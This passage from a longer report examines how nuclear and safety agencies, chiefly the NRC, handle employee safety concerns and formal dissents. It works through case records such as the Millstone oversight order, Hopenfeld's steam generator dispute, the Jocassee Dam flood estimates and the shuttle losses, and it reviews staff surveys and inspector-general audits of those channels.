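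The team wanted the NRC to develop a survey that could show whether workers felt free to raise concerns. Without one, a low number of complaints could mean either that a plant was safe or that its workers were afraid to raise them.

### Millstone's failed program

Millstone already had a concerns program when the review team came to Connecticut in October 1993. Its director attended the meeting with the vice president in charge of the plant, according to an NRC transcript.

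Workers had been raising concerns about safety and retaliation at Millstone's three reactors since the late 1980s. One engineer disputed the handling of spent fuel and the treatment of a check valve at Unit 1. NRC investigators later recounted that the engineer told the company in writing that its answers were unsatisfactory, lost faith in a task force on the issues, and then went to both the concerns program and the NRC. In autumn 1995, the NRC found potential violations in refuelling and in the cooling of the spent fuel pool at Unit 1.

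Unit 1 shut down for refuelling that November. The company shut down the other two reactors in early 1996 because of faults in safety equipment. In June the NRC decided that none of the three could restart without the commissioners' approval.

The NRC's *Order Requiring Independent Third-Party Oversight of Northeast Nuclear Energy Company's Implementation* (1996) described how the employee concerns program at Millstone had failed. Workers had taken an average of 42 allegations a year to the NRC. The company's own studies since 1991 had repeatedly found that managers failed to fix known problems and tended to punish people who raised them. In January 1996, the company concluded that the program was still ineffective, partly because executives had never properly supported it. An NRC group that examined ten years of cases reached similar conclusions that September, and described a workplace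 that "did not tolerate dissenting views".

The order, issued on October 24, 1996, gave the company 60 days to produce a plan for handling safety concerns and preventing retaliation. The company also had to pay for an outside overseer that the NRC approved. The overseer's staff had to have no previous role in the Millstone activities they would examine, and they were to have free access to the site. At least once a quarter, they had to report to the NRC and the company at the same time, and the company had to answer every recommendation. No reactor could restart until the plan and the oversight were in place.

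### Independent oversight and restart

Northeast Nuclear Energy Company chose Little Harbor Consultants, whose members had experience with concerns programs at other plants. NRC staff checked the consultants' backgrounds, interviewed them by telephone and required sworn statements that they had no financial ties to the company. The consultants' contract also barred them from working for the company for 12 months after the oversight ended, so that they would not write favorable reports to win more business (Travers (1999), in *Closure of Order Requiring Independent, Third-Party Oversight of Northeast Nuclear Energy Company's*).

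Little Harbor interviewed 239 workers in the summer of 1997 and 298 in February 1998, from every department. It asked whether they would raise concerns and whether they trusted the company to handle those concerns properly. Its staff also read case files, sat in on intake interviews and investigated alleged retaliation themselves. They graded the plant on each of 12 features of a strong safety culture, using a scale from red to green with three shades of yellow in between. A grade of red or the lowest yellow was not good enough for the plant to restart.

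According to Callan, the consultants found in July 1997 that staff in the rebuilt concerns program were not following its manual and that some workers had lost confidence in the program. That summer the company punished two contractors who worked on motor-operated valves, then decided it had been wrong and reversed the punishment. In response, it created a board of senior managers to review serious disciplinary action before it took effect. By April 1998 the company had answered all but four of Little Harbor's approximately 111 recommendations, though the consultants still wanted to examine 40 of the answers further.

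| Measure at Millstone | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Concerns program staff | 3 to 4 before the order | About 25 in April 1998 |
| Concerns taken to the company | 96 in 1996 | 199 in 1997 |
| Allegations taken to the NRC | 71 in 1996 | 74 in 1997 |
| Workers' rating of their managers, from 1 to 8 | 4.71 in November 1996 | 5.80 in November 1997 |
| Work groups or areas with known problems | 33 in mid-1997 | 9 in March 1998 |

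Workers at the plant took 74 allegations to the NRC in 1997, the most for any US nuclear plant. Although that total could suggest failure, the number of concerns they took to the company had doubled, and the ratio of those concerns to NRC allegations had risen from 1.4 to 2.7. The company substantiated about 55% of its concerns in both years. If its judgments were sound, the extra concerns were as well founded as the earlier ones, and workers had probably become more willing to speak.

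Other measures are less convincing. The fall in problem areas partly reflected a change in how the company counted them. Little Harbor reported that 88% of the program users it contacted would use it again, but that figure excludes anyone too frightened to try it. The interviews across all departments were a better check. So was the NRC staff's review of 18 case files, which found unbiased investigations and only minor faults.

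The commissioners authorised Unit 3 to restart in June 1998. In January 1999, Travers, Callan's successor, recommended ending the oversight because the program had kept up its performance and allegations to the NRC had fallen substantially over the previous four to five months. One commissioner voted for the recommendation and supported the company's plan to keep Little Harbor as a consultant (NRC, 1999).

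That plan meant lifting the 12-month ban on further work. NRC staff didn't object, since they thought the consultants had been suitably critical and local residents trusted them. There is no sign that the prospect of a contract had softened the consultants' reports, but a future overseer might reasonably expect the same exception. Millstone is still the best evidence here that a failed program can recover. During the recovery, however, the company could not restart its reactors without satisfying the regulator. The program also had what Little Harbor called an extraordinary level of resources, and few companies would assign 25 people to one voluntarily.

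### Watts Bar

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned utility, had both an employee concerns program and an inspector general. In 1986 it promised the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) that the inspector general would review the program periodically, according to the TVA Office of the Inspector General. In January 2016, someone complained to the inspector general's hotline about a hostile atmosphere among the operators at TVA's Watts Bar plant in Tennessee. The inspector general's investigators passed what they learned to the NRC, according to the office's *Request for Final Action* (2017).

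The NRC sent TVA a chilled work environment letter on March 23. The NRC was concerned that some operators did not feel free to raise safety concerns and that people outside the control room had unduly influenced them, according to TMIA's *NRC Schedules Meeting with TVA to Discuss Watts Bar Work Environment*. The NRC had found no serious safety problem but gave TVA 30 days to produce a plan, NewsChannel 5's *NRC Flags TVA Plant's 'Chilled' Work Environment* reported.

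TVA maintained that the fear was confined to the operations department. Its inspector general hired consultants to check, and concluded in April 2017 that several departments had the problem, including "the Employee Concerns Program itself" (quoted in the Times Free Press' *TVA inspector general says safety culture problems remain at Watts Bar*). Three-quarters of the program's own staff thought they worked in a chilled environment. TVA preferred to call it "degraded", according to a passage of the report quoted in Sohn's *Concerns pile up at Watts Bar Nuclear Plant*. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Watts Bar Lacks a Proper Safety Culture* says that TVA's lawyers had restricted the wording the program's staff could use, and that this helps explain why TVA kept reporting a problem in only one department.

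A concerns program can hardly reassure frightened operators if its own investigators fear their managers. An outside channel exposed the problem. Watts Bar workers took 35 allegations to the NRC in 2016, more than workers at any other US plant that year.

After mediation in June 2017, TVA accepted a long list of corrective actions at Watts Bar in a binding order (Southeast Compact Commission, *Public Meeting Held re Safety Concerns at Watts Bar Nuclear Power Plant*). The NRC did not shut the plant down. TVA later removed staff from its concerns program, and Senator Edward Markey asked the NRC whether this would make the problem worse. TVA replied that the program still existed and was one of several "multiple, equal paths" for raising concerns (The News Courier, *NRC questioned over nuke oversight*).

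### The Department of Energy's two procedures

The US Department of Energy, whose sites include nuclear weapons plants and laboratories, has both an employee concerns program and a separate differing professional opinion (DPO) process. Under a policy that the department adopted in 2006 and has since cancelled, employees could report concerns through the program, and could also use the DPO process for technical issues in environment, safety and health.

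The Department of Energy's current DPO order, *Differing Professional Opinions for Technical Issues Involving Environmental, Safety, and Health* (2011), was changed in 2016. Its scope is narrower than that of the NRC's program, which also accepts legal and policy disagreements. Employees must first try to settle the issue through routine procedures. The department expects DPOs only in rare cases, when those attempts have failed and the issue could significantly affect the environment, safety or health.

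A site with both a differing professional opinion (DPO) process and an employee concerns program can handle technical disputes separately from complaints of retaliation, as the NRC does. The Department of Energy's *Policy and Guidance* page still listed the DPO order and the employee concerns program in April 2026.

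## Case records of staff who disputed a risk estimate

Several disputes over risk estimates have records that run from the first objection to what people learned years later. Three come from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), one from NASA and one from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA).

### Hopenfeld and the steam generator tubes

In a pressurised water reactor, radioactive water from the core flows through thin metal tubes in a steam generator and boils the clean water around them. If a tube breaks, radioactive water can reach the outside air without passing through the containment, the heavy structure around the reactor. By 2000, about 11 tubes had ruptured at Western-designed plants, according to the NRC's *Voltage-Based Alternative Repair Criteria* (2001).

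Plants had to plug or repair any tube that had lost more than 40% of its wall thickness. In the early 1990s they were finding narrow cracks whose depth the standard electrical test could not measure, and some faced plugging hundreds or thousands of tubes. The industry proposed leaving a cracked tube in service if the test signal was weak enough. The NRC accepted this at one plant in 1992. In 1995 it set general thresholds of 1 volt for narrower tubes and 2 volts for wider ones, and it later approved the method for 27 reactors, according to its *Resolution of Generic Safety Issue 163*.

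Joram Hopenfeld, a member of the NRC's research staff, objected in December 1991 because he was worried about a break in the main steam line outside the containment. Pressure on the clean side of the steam generator tubes would collapse, and cracked tubes would leak or burst. Reactor water would escape through the broken pipe, followed by the emergency cooling water pumped in from a storage tank. If the operators failed to slow the injection and cool the reactor before the tank ran dry, the core would melt with an open path to the outside, known as a containment bypass.

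Hopenfeld multiplied three assumed values: a frequency of one steam line break in 10,000 reactor-years, a probability of 1 that the tubes would then leak as badly as if one had ruptured, and a probability of 1 that the operators would fail. He also estimated the risk from an accident that began with a ruptured tube.

| | NRC staff | Hopenfeld |
|---|---|---|
| Operators fail after a steam line break | 0.001 | About 1 |
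| Containment bypass from a steam line break, per year | 0.0000007 | 0.0001 |
| Operators fail after a tube rupture | 0.001 | About 0.1 |
| Containment bypass from a tube rupture, per year | 0.0000005 | About 0.0001 |

Hopenfeld's estimate for a steam line break was about 140 times the staff's. The disagreement was about what would happen after the break. NRC risk studies assumed that these breaks were more common than he did, at 6.8 in 10,000 reactor-years for one type of plant.

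Hopenfeld first filed a differing professional view, the informal stage that the NRC later abolished, and then a formal differing professional opinion (DPO) in July 1994. The NRC opened a separate safety issue on tube leaks in 1992 and ranked it high priority in 1997, according to its *Issue 163*. In July 2000 William Travers, the executive director for operations, asked the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to act as the review panel, after the NRC had failed to find suitable staff members whom Hopenfeld would accept. The committee was more independent than a staff panel, but it had already written four letters on the subject between 1994 and 1997. Hopenfeld pointed this out, and the committee promised to try to limit the influence of its earlier positions.

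Four committee members and a professor from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology spent one day hearing from Hopenfeld and another NRC engineer, R. Spence, and two days hearing from the staff. Their report explains why the two sets of figures were so far apart. If one tube fails during a steam line break, the operators need about 2.9 hours and have between 4.3 and 13.1 hours. The reviewers thought 1 in 1,000 was a reasonable estimate of the probability of operator failure when only one tube ruptured. If ten tubes fail, the probability rises to between 3 in 1,000 and 2 in 100. If 15 fail, the operators have 66 minutes for a critical step that takes 40, and the probability is about 1 in 5. With enough broken tubes, it approaches 1, as Hopenfeld had assumed.

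So either side's figure could be right, depending on how many tubes broke together. Nobody had good data on that, because a main steam line had never broken at an operating reactor. Spence had experienced a sudden loss of pressure at an unfuelled reactor in the early 1970s and said that even talking in the control room could be difficult. The staff could cite ten tube ruptures without core damage. But in those events the operators took an average of 61 minutes to complete actions expected within 30 under the regulations, and none had involved a broken steam line.

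The reviewers answered Hopenfeld's arguments one at a time, and the NRC then spent years on the points they had left open.

| Hopenfeld's argument | Reviewers' answer in 2001 | What later work found |
|---|---|---|
| Shock and vibration would crack more tubes | Plausible, and the staff lacked a sound analysis | The extra loads were low |
| A jet from one cracked tube would cut its neighbours | Unlikely, but the experiments should be finished | The tests agreed |
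| Cracks plugged by corrosion would open | The staff's reply was persuasive | The NRC saw no need for more work |
| The staff underestimated tube failures in severe accidents | Unresolved | The NRC was still studying it in 2009 |
| The staff misjudged how much radioactive iodine would escape | The staff's position was not technically defensible | A review panel rated the issue of low safety significance |

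In the iodine dispute, Hopenfeld was right about an error that turned out to matter little. When a reactor's pressure or power changes suddenly, damaged fuel releases iodine much faster than usual. The staff multiplied the normal release rate by 500 and believed this exaggerated the danger about fifteenfold. Hopenfeld objected that the multiplier seemed to be larger when the water initially contained little iodine. The reviewers agreed with him about the pattern and found that the staff's supposed safety margin came from misreading the data. The staff kept the factor of 500 anyway. The advisory committee asked again in 2004 for a better physical explanation, but later did not object to dropping the issue.

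On the main question, the reviewers concluded that the new repair criteria could adequately protect the public. Travers closed the DPO on March 5, 2001, more than nine years after Hopenfeld's first filing, and the staff began a research programme on the reviewers' recommendations. In 2009 the NRC declared that the concerns about steam line breaks, the repair criteria and iodine were "not substantiated". The advisory committee agreed that the issue could be closed, but still thought the staff should not use their formula relating voltage to leakage in the wider tubes.

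That verdict is strong evidence against several of the ways Hopenfeld thought damage would spread, but weaker evidence that the staff's estimate was right in 1991, because the plants had changed since then. Many had replaced their steam generators, and by September 2007 all US pressurised water reactors had adopted new inspection rules. The NRC acknowledged that the earlier rules had not necessarily ensured that the tubes would hold.

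The question that lasted longest concerned severe accidents that start elsewhere in the plant and heat the tubes until they burst. The staff had predicted that other parts of the cooling system would fail first and relieve the pressure, but the 2001 reviewers thought the computer models were too optimistic about how hot and cold steam would mix. The advisory committee was still sending technical explanations to the staff in the NRC's *Resolution of Certain Items Identified by the ACRS in NUREG-1740* (2004). In *Tools and Methods for Assessing the Risk Associated with Consequential Steam Generator Tube Rupture* (2018), Azarm and Sancaktar described such accidents as a potentially significant part of a plant's risk and reported that the NRC was only then publishing its latest study.

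### Jocassee Dam and the Oconee plant

Jocassee Dam in South Carolina is 385 feet high and stands upstream of Oconee, a nuclear plant with three reactors. Duke Energy runs both. If the dam failed, the water would overwhelm a second dam and flood the plant, including the emergency building meant to keep the reactors cool when all other cooling systems fail. Duke calculated that the probability of core damage would then be 1 unless workers could improvise cooling with portable pumps.

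The NRC had raised the danger in 1977, and a Duke study in 1992 found that the water could pour over the emergency building's five-foot walls, according to ENR's *Duke Devising Contingency Shutdown Plan for Oconee Unit*. In 1995 Duke said that the threat was lower than it had thought. NRC inspectors concluded in 2006 that the dam was more likely to fail than Duke had estimated, and in 2007 the staff reviewed the frequency that Duke had used.

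Melanie Galloway, of the NRC's risk assessment division, filed a non-concurrence in April 2009 against a draft letter to Duke. She wrote in her form, released as the NRC's *Non-Concurrence Process*, that no other event that could start an accident at Oconee carried as much risk. She wanted the NRC to make Duke consider water flowing over the top of the dam, answer questions about earthquakes and meet a deadline. Her supervisor, Mark Cunningham, thought it was more important to send the letter promptly and deal with her other points later, but he encouraged her to keep raising them.

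Galloway compared the risk from the dam with the reduction in risk from improvements that Duke was already making against fires, tornadoes and other hazards. Together, these improvements would reduce the plant's core damage frequency by about 0.00008 a year. The NRC blacked out her figure for the dam, but a colleague later used a failure probability of 0.0002 a year. At that probability, if dam failure were certain to cause core damage, the dam would add about two and a half times as much risk as all the improvements removed.

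#### Counting failed dams

In March 2010 Vail, Ferrante and Mitman (2010), in *Generic Failure Rate Evaluation for Jocassee Dam*, showed how the NRC's risk analysts had reached their estimate. They counted US rockfill dams more than 50 feet high, added up the years each had stood since 1900, and got 21,490 dam-years. They found six relevant failures in that period, so the failure rate was:

6 ÷ 21,490 ≈ 0.00028 a year, or about 1 in 3,600.

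To express their uncertainty, they started with the record of all large dams, whose failure rate was 0.00032 a year, and used Bayes' rule to update it with the rockfill dams. They represented the broader record by a gamma distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a rate, and gave it the weight of 0.8333 failures in 2,589 dam-years. The update then needs only addition:

(0.8333 + 6) ÷ (2,589 + 21,490) ≈ 0.00028.

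The 5th to 95th percentile range was 0.00013 to 0.00048. According to an NRC document that the group PEER obtained through a lawsuit and quoted, the estimated frequency of dam failure was "an order of magnitude" higher than in previous assessments. If that comparison applies to Jocassee, the earlier estimates were around 3 in 100,000.

The estimated failure rate depended heavily on which dams the analysts counted. They left out dams that failed during construction or soon afterwards, because Jocassee had stood since 1973. They included a dam that held mine waste, even though builders may follow lower standards for such dams. They also counted failures of dams made partly of rockfill, but included only pure rockfill dams in the main total of dam-years, which would tend to make the rate too high. The similar rate for all large dams suggests that this did not distort the result much. A bigger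 limitation is that the databases did not show how well each dam had been built or maintained, so Vail and colleagues could not tell whether Jocassee was better than average.

#### Mitman's objection

One of the analysts, Jeff Mitman, filed his own non-concurrence in January 2011, when the NRC was preparing to tell Duke that its flood study used "bounding" assumptions, meaning assumptions severe enough to cover the worst case. *Non-Concurrence Process* (Mitman, 2011) gives the chance of dam failure as "approximately" 0.0002 a year, slightly lower than the 0.00028 in the document it cites. Mitman objected mainly to the water level. Duke had assumed that both lakes were at the top of their normal range when the dam failed, although the NRC had told it in April 2009 to try a variety of levels.

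Higher water would make the dam more likely to fail, deepen the flood and leave less time to respond. Even under Duke's assumptions, water would pour over the lower dam about two hours after the upper one failed and peak at the emergency building in under four. It would destroy the bridges on all three access roads, leaving helicopters as the only way to reach the site. If both lakes were filled to the tops of their dams, there would be about 20% more water. Mitman also calculated that a storm 40% as severe as the theoretical maximum would push the upper lake just above the assumed level, even with every outlet working.

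The staff responsible for the disputed document, which was sponsored by the NRC's dam safety officer, George Wilson, replied 15 days later. They agreed that higher water could make the flood worse, but they had studied only a failure on a "sunny day", with no storm or earthquake, because they considered other kinds of failure not credible. They wrote that federal dam inspectors had examined Jocassee every year and that the spillways could handle the largest expected flood. If the water rose too high, they expected that two smaller earth dikes would probably give way first and partly drain the lake without endangering Oconee. They offered to explain in the letter that "bounding" referred only to a sunny-day failure. Mitman maintained the objection after reading the reply.

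The staff had a reasonable case that the dam would not overflow, but their failure estimate included dams that had overflowed. The analysts had counted four failures since 1940, including one during a flood and one after operators pumped in too much water. Removing those two leaves 2 failures in 13,889 dam-years, or 0.00014 a year. This roughly halves the estimate, and leaks or other weaknesses would still have to account for a frequency above 1 in 10,000. Mitman also pointed out that neither Duke nor the NRC had calculated how often severe storms would strike the lake.

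Lawrence Criscione, another NRC risk engineer, sent the agency's chair a letter about the matter in September 2012. According to PEER, he wrote that more than 16 feet of water could pass over the emergency building's five-foot wall. The NRC had already warned plants in March 2012 that a figure they used to dismiss dam failures might be too low.

Duke built or improved flood walls and moved some power lines and equipment to safer places. In June 2016 the NRC found that these changes would adequately protect the reactors if Jocassee failed (*NRC Agrees Modifications to South Carolina Nuclear Plant Adequate If Dam Fails*, Occupational Health & Safety, 2016). The inspectors had challenged Duke's estimate ten years earlier. The NRC had accepted the analysts' central point, that the plant needed protection against a dam failure, but in 2011 its staff had rejected Mitman's demand to assume a more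 severe flood.

Jocassee Dam's survival since 1973 does not yet show which side had the better estimate. A dam with a 0.00028 chance of failing each year has about a 98.5% chance of surviving 53 years, so both sides would expect Jocassee to be standing today.

### Peck and earthquakes at Diablo Canyon

Michael Peck was the NRC's senior resident inspector at Diablo Canyon, a nuclear plant on the California coast. In 2008 researchers discovered the Shoreline fault nearby. According to Peck's DPO, reproduced in Friends of the Earth's *Differing Professional Opinion*, the plant's owner, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), reported in 2011 that three local faults could shake the ground considerably harder than the earthquake used in the plant's design.

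In emails released in the NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) / Privacy Act (PA) Request*, Peck said he assumed that all the seismic studies were correct, and he did not offer a rival probability. He objected that the NRC had not enforced the plant's licence. He thought PG&E needed to amend it to include the new findings, and that the NRC had not properly established whether safety equipment met its requirements in the meantime. The same licensing question could arise with floods or cooling systems.

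Peck's DPO noted no immediate or significant safety issue, according to a summary in the Santa Barbara Independent's *Diablo's Former Inspector Explains*. Peck argued that operating outside the licensed design eroded safety margins. An engineer could therefore accept the NRC's view that the plant would survive an earthquake and still agree with Peck that it was violating its licence.

Peck had tried a non-concurrence before filing the DPO on July 19, 2013. The NRC sent the DPO to Eric Leeds, who had to appoint the panel and issue a decision. Leeds headed the office whose position Peck was disputing. Peck objected to one proposed panel member because that person worked in the same division as the main author of the NRC's reply to the non-concurrence. According to Peck, this author had also made allegations against him to the inspector general, who had cleared him. The NRC instead chose someone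 else from the same division, which Peck seemed willing to accept if the author played no part in the review.

The NRC's goal at the time was to decide within 120 calendar days, but it took 302. The agency extended the deadline four times, citing a government shutdown, staff leave, the complexity of the case and the need for more information from PG&E. Forming the panel took about 23 business days after the NRC accepted the DPO, longer than the agency's March 2026 goals allow for an entire case.

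The panel ruled against Peck, New Times reported. He appealed in June 2014, and the executive director for operations rejected the appeal on September 9, after 77 days, within the agency's goal. The NRC answered that there was more than one appropriate way to evaluate the new earthquake information, according to the Santa Barbara Independent. The agency released its response on September 10, within an hour of a PG&E report that also found the plant safe, according to *Solid Ground* in New Times.

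The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Diablo Canyon* argues that Peck was right. The group obtained internal messages showing that NRC reviewers had found PG&E's 2011 request for a licence amendment unacceptable and had planned to reject it. The messages support Peck's claim that the licensing question was unresolved, but they do not show that the plant was likely to fail in an earthquake, which Peck had not claimed.

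### NASA's two lost shuttles

NASA had no formal dispute on file over its most famous gap between risk estimates, which concerned the chance of losing a space shuttle. The shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the presidential commission that investigated, found that the estimates ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight. In an appendix to the commission's report, he wrote that the higher figures came from working engineers and the very low ones from managers.

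Feynman pointed out that a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 would mean launching a shuttle every day for 300 years and expecting to lose only one. He compared this with the record of uncrewed solid-fuel rockets, for which a safety official had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights, or about 1 in 25. The count included early mistakes in new designs, so a mature rocket might fail about once in 50 flights. Feynman thought careful selection and inspection could improve on this, perhaps to better than 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000.

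The shuttles flew 135 missions and two vehicles were lost, about 1 in 68. If the risk were 1 in 100,000 per flight, the chance of losing two or more in 135 flights would be about one in a million, compared with almost 40% if it were 1 in 100. Few disputes over a probability are resolved this clearly, and this one took 25 more years of flights.

Engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the booster rockets, had also objected to the Challenger launch itself. The night before, they warned that the cold could stop the rubber seals between the booster sections from working. Their managers at first agreed and recommended against launching, but reversed the recommendation after NASA officials challenged it. The senior officials who made the final decision to launch did not know about the engineers' objection.

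In January 2003 a piece of foam struck the wing of the shuttle Columbia during launch. Engineers asked for military or intelligence images of the damage, and accident investigators later identified three requests. Managers turned them down or let them lapse. Rodney Rocha, an engineer who had helped lead the analysis of the impact, wrote an email strongly criticising the refusal but did not send it up the chain of command. Columbia broke apart on its return, killing all seven astronauts.

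NASA now has a rule for dissenting opinions. An employee who disagrees with a decision can support it anyway or ask higher management to review it. For a review, the two sides write down the facts they agree on, their positions and reasons, and their recommendations. They take the dispute to the next level of management and, if necessary, up to the agency's administrator. NASA also has separate lines of authority for engineering and safety, so an engineer can raise a concern with someone outside the project. Unlike the NRC's DPO, the process does not require a panel, and people can use it before a launch.

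In 2006, NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its safety chief, Bryan O'Connor, voted against launching the shuttle Discovery because more foam might come off its fuel tank. Michael Griffin, the administrator, approved the launch. Scolese and O'Connor did not appeal, partly because the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery returned safely, but that tells us little about who was right, since a shuttle with a 1 in 50 risk of being lost would still return 49 times out of 50. Griffin knew about the objection and had to take responsibility for overruling it, unlike the officials who launched Challenger.

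### Chemists at the Environmental Protection Agency

The EPA assesses new chemicals before companies can sell them in the United States. Its scientists identify the harm a chemical could do, estimate how much of it people will encounter, and judge the resulting risk. In 2021 several of these scientists complained publicly that managers had removed or played down hazards in their assessments. They said the changes made chemicals look safer than the evidence justified.

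This kind of change is harder to spot than a disagreement over a number. If a manager removes cancer from the list of possible harms, nobody calculates the cancer risk. The final document then contains no low estimate for a reader to question, and only someone with the earlier draft can see what is missing.

The scientists complained to the EPA's inspector general, who found in September 2024 that managers had retaliated against three of them. This happened even though managers were already supposed to welcome differing scientific views under the EPA's scientific integrity policy. The findings on retaliation do not show whether the changes to the assessments were scientifically correct, because managers can also punish someone for a mistaken objection.

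### What case records can and cannot show

A case file is most useful for checking whether the reviewers answered the dissenter's objection. Hopenfeld's reviewers did, and they found that the two estimates differed because of the number of broken tubes. Mitman asked for a flood study with higher water, but received an explanation of why the staff had chosen a scenario with normal water. The agency rejected the dissenter's main demand in both cases, so counting outcomes would make the two reviews look equally good.

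The files also show how dissent channels work when agreeing with the dissenter would be expensive. Plugging thousands of tubes could shorten the life of a steam generator, and protecting Oconee meant building walls. Such costs are a good reason to check who conducted the review and whether that person had already defended the disputed position, though they do not prove that anyone reached a dishonest conclusion.

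These cases cannot show how often dissenters are right, because people remember some disputes much more readily than others. Suppose an agency has 100 disputes, and the dissenter is right in 10. If half of the correct dissenters become well known, perhaps after an accident, but only 1 in 20 of the mistaken ones do, the public will hear of five dissenters who were right and four or five who were wrong. Dissenters will seem right about half the time, when the true figure is 10%.

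The bias can also be in the opposite direction, because the NRC does not publish DPOs that employees withdraw after an official agrees with them. A fair estimate would require a random sample of all disputes, including withdrawn ones.

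## Surveys and audits of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's channels

Since 1987 the NRC has studied its dissent channels by reading case files, interviewing dissenters and surveying staff. In a 1994 survey of all employees, 25% thought the climate for using the differing professional opinion (DPO) process was favourable, 40% thought it was not, and 33% had no opinion. Some respondents described filing as "suicidal to your career". The agency's Office of Enforcement cited these results in a later study of reprisal, which appears in the NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018).

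### The 2000 audit

In a 1998 survey, only 31% of staff believed the process functioned properly. That result partly prompted the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Review of NRC's Differing Professional View/Differing Professional Opinion Program* (2000). The auditors reviewed five years of files and interviewed 59 people, including 27 who had filed a differing professional opinion or an informal differing professional view.

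| Question | Answers from the 27 filers |
|---|---|
| Was the program effective? | 11 said no, 10 disagreed with them, 6 had no opinion |
| Did the reviewers directly address your issue? | 9 said yes |
| Was the case handled in good time? | 12 said yes, 8 said no, 7 had no opinion |
| Did anyone tell you about delays? | 5 said yes |
| Does filing lead to some form of retaliation? | 16 said yes |
| Would you use the program again? | 18 said yes, 3 said never |

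At least seven of the 27 filers must have believed that retaliation occurs and still been willing to file again. Some said the issue mattered enough to them to file again. But all 27 had already filed once, so their answers are weak evidence about colleagues who had kept quiet.

The auditors also collected 30 instances of perceived retaliation or chilling effect from 18 employees. At least 11 were complaints about the review itself, such as a panel that ignored an issue, a late decision or a panel that managers never set up. Such failures can discourage people without being punishment. Others looked more like reprisal. Four involved damage to performance appraisals or careers, three involved investigations or allegations of wrongdoing against the people who had raised an issue, and two involved employees who lost work in their own field. The auditors reported all 30 as perceptions and did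 not rule on the managers' motives.

The files gave firmer evidence about delay. The NRC's guidelines allowed 49 days for an informal view, but average times at the seven offices examined ranged from 45 to 198 days, and only one office met the goal. DPOs took about 200 days on average, excluding two very slow cases that would have raised the average to more than 900. One of the two had been open for six years, so it may have been the DPO that Hopenfeld filed in 1994 about steam generator tubes. The agency also lacked an accurate list of its DPOs.

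In one case, the members of the first panel reported to a director who disagreed with the dissenter, and they rejected the dissent. A second panel, whose members did not report to that director, reversed the decision. One case cannot prove that the first panel was biased, but it shows why the auditors wanted panel members with no authority over the filer, and why it also matters whom the panel members report to.

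Travers, then the executive director for operations, objected to judging the process by whether filers were satisfied. He argued that it "is about disclosure, not about consensus", and that accuracy, completeness and timeliness were better criteria. His objection is fair, since people who lose an argument are often unhappy with whoever decided it. But the program was also doing badly on timeliness, one of the criteria he proposed.

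### How many dissents were useful

In 2001 Travers appointed five senior managers and a union representative to review the process. They examined all 47 cases the agency had received and processed since the previous review in 1994, according to NRC's *Differing Professional Views or Opinions* (2002). They also interviewed 19 filers and review panel members, along with senior managers. They did not repeat the staff survey, because they thought the inspector general's work reflected current opinion reasonably well.

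The group found that nobody was in charge of the whole program and that its two stages largely duplicated each other. It recommended a single program manager, one formal stage with a simple appeal, and a limit of 120 calendar days for almost every case. The NRC merged the two stages in 2004.

Its review of the files also gives a rare estimate of how often dissent was valuable. The members looked for filers who deserved recognition, based on the significance of the issue, the quality of the submission and its effect on the agency's work. They picked out 16 cases, then rejected three as not significant enough. The agency had already adequately recognised the filers in six of the remaining 13, and the group recommended awards or letters of commendation for the other seven. So a group made up mostly of managers thought the contribution was worth rewarding in about 28% of cases (13 of 47). Two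 of the seven had led to "changed and improved regulatory decisions".

The group reviewed every case on file, but members did not review cases in which they had been involved. The figure does not estimate how often dissenters were right. An employee could be right about something minor, or right about something serious that the agency then ignored, and being ignored would have counted against the submission's effect on the agency's work.

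### Surveys of people who refused to concur

The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Non-Concurrence Process* (2010) examined non-concurrence, the process for objecting to drafts. Auditors interviewed 17 people who had filed an objection, 14 who were responsible for the disputed documents and 12 who had to sign them. They concluded that the process was valuable and generally worked as intended, but found that 70% of the people they interviewed misunderstood their rights, roles or responsibilities. The NRC had budgeted $3,000 that year for all its differing views programs, plus the equivalent of one and a half full-time employees to run the DPO and non-concurrence processes.

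Some employees claimed that managers had lowered their performance ratings because they had filed objections. According to the NRC reprisal study, the auditors confirmed that several filers' scores fell in the next rating period but could not link the lower scores directly to the objections. Comparing filers with colleagues who did similar work over the same years might have helped, since some ratings fall every year for other reasons.

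The Office of Enforcement then surveyed people who had filed non-concurrences between 2007 and 2013, and the agency published the results in June 2014. According to Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent*, 75% of respondents reported poor performance reviews after filing, 63% felt excluded from work activities, 25% thought they had missed promotions and 25% reported verbal abuse. Only 32% said that decision-makers had fully considered their views.

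Government Executive did not give the number of respondents, and the NRC later redacted it from the reprisal study. The four figures for harm could come from only eight people. But no fraction of eight rounds to 32%, so more people may have answered the question about whether decision-makers considered their views. The survey asked people to select every consequence they had suffered, but had no separate question about whether they had suffered any. The office added one in 2016. If the 2013 percentages left out people who selected nothing, the 75% describes only people who selected at least one consequence.

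Nuke Power Talk's *NRC and the Non-Concurrence Process* (2014), a blog post defending the process, pointed out that the sample was very small and that unhappy people are more likely to answer such surveys. The results could also be biased in the other direction, because the employees who suffered most may have left the agency or distrusted a promise of anonymity.

In a statement in Michele Kearney's Nuclear Wire (2014), the Office of Enforcement acknowledged that some users of the non-concurrence process felt they had suffered for filing, but said it was encouraged that most employees knew about the process and would be willing to use it. An NRC spokesman told Government Executive that the head of the risk analysis division had objected to a staff paper that January and still had the same job. That example is not very reassuring, since only a few months had passed and a division head is probably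 safer than most dissenters.

### Surveys of all staff

The inspector general has surveyed the whole agency periodically since 1998. In 2015, 70% of employees responded, down from 79% in 2012 and 87% in 2009. The NRC reprisal study compares the 2015 answers with those from earlier surveys.

| Statement | Agreed earlier | Agreed in 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Most of the time it is safe to speak up | 45% (1998) | 77% |
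| People can take the truth up the chain of command without fear of reprisal | 37% (2002) | 64% |
| I can raise any concern without fear of retaliation | About 73% (2012) | 68% |
| Managers actively try to detect and prevent retaliation | 57% (2012) | 49% |

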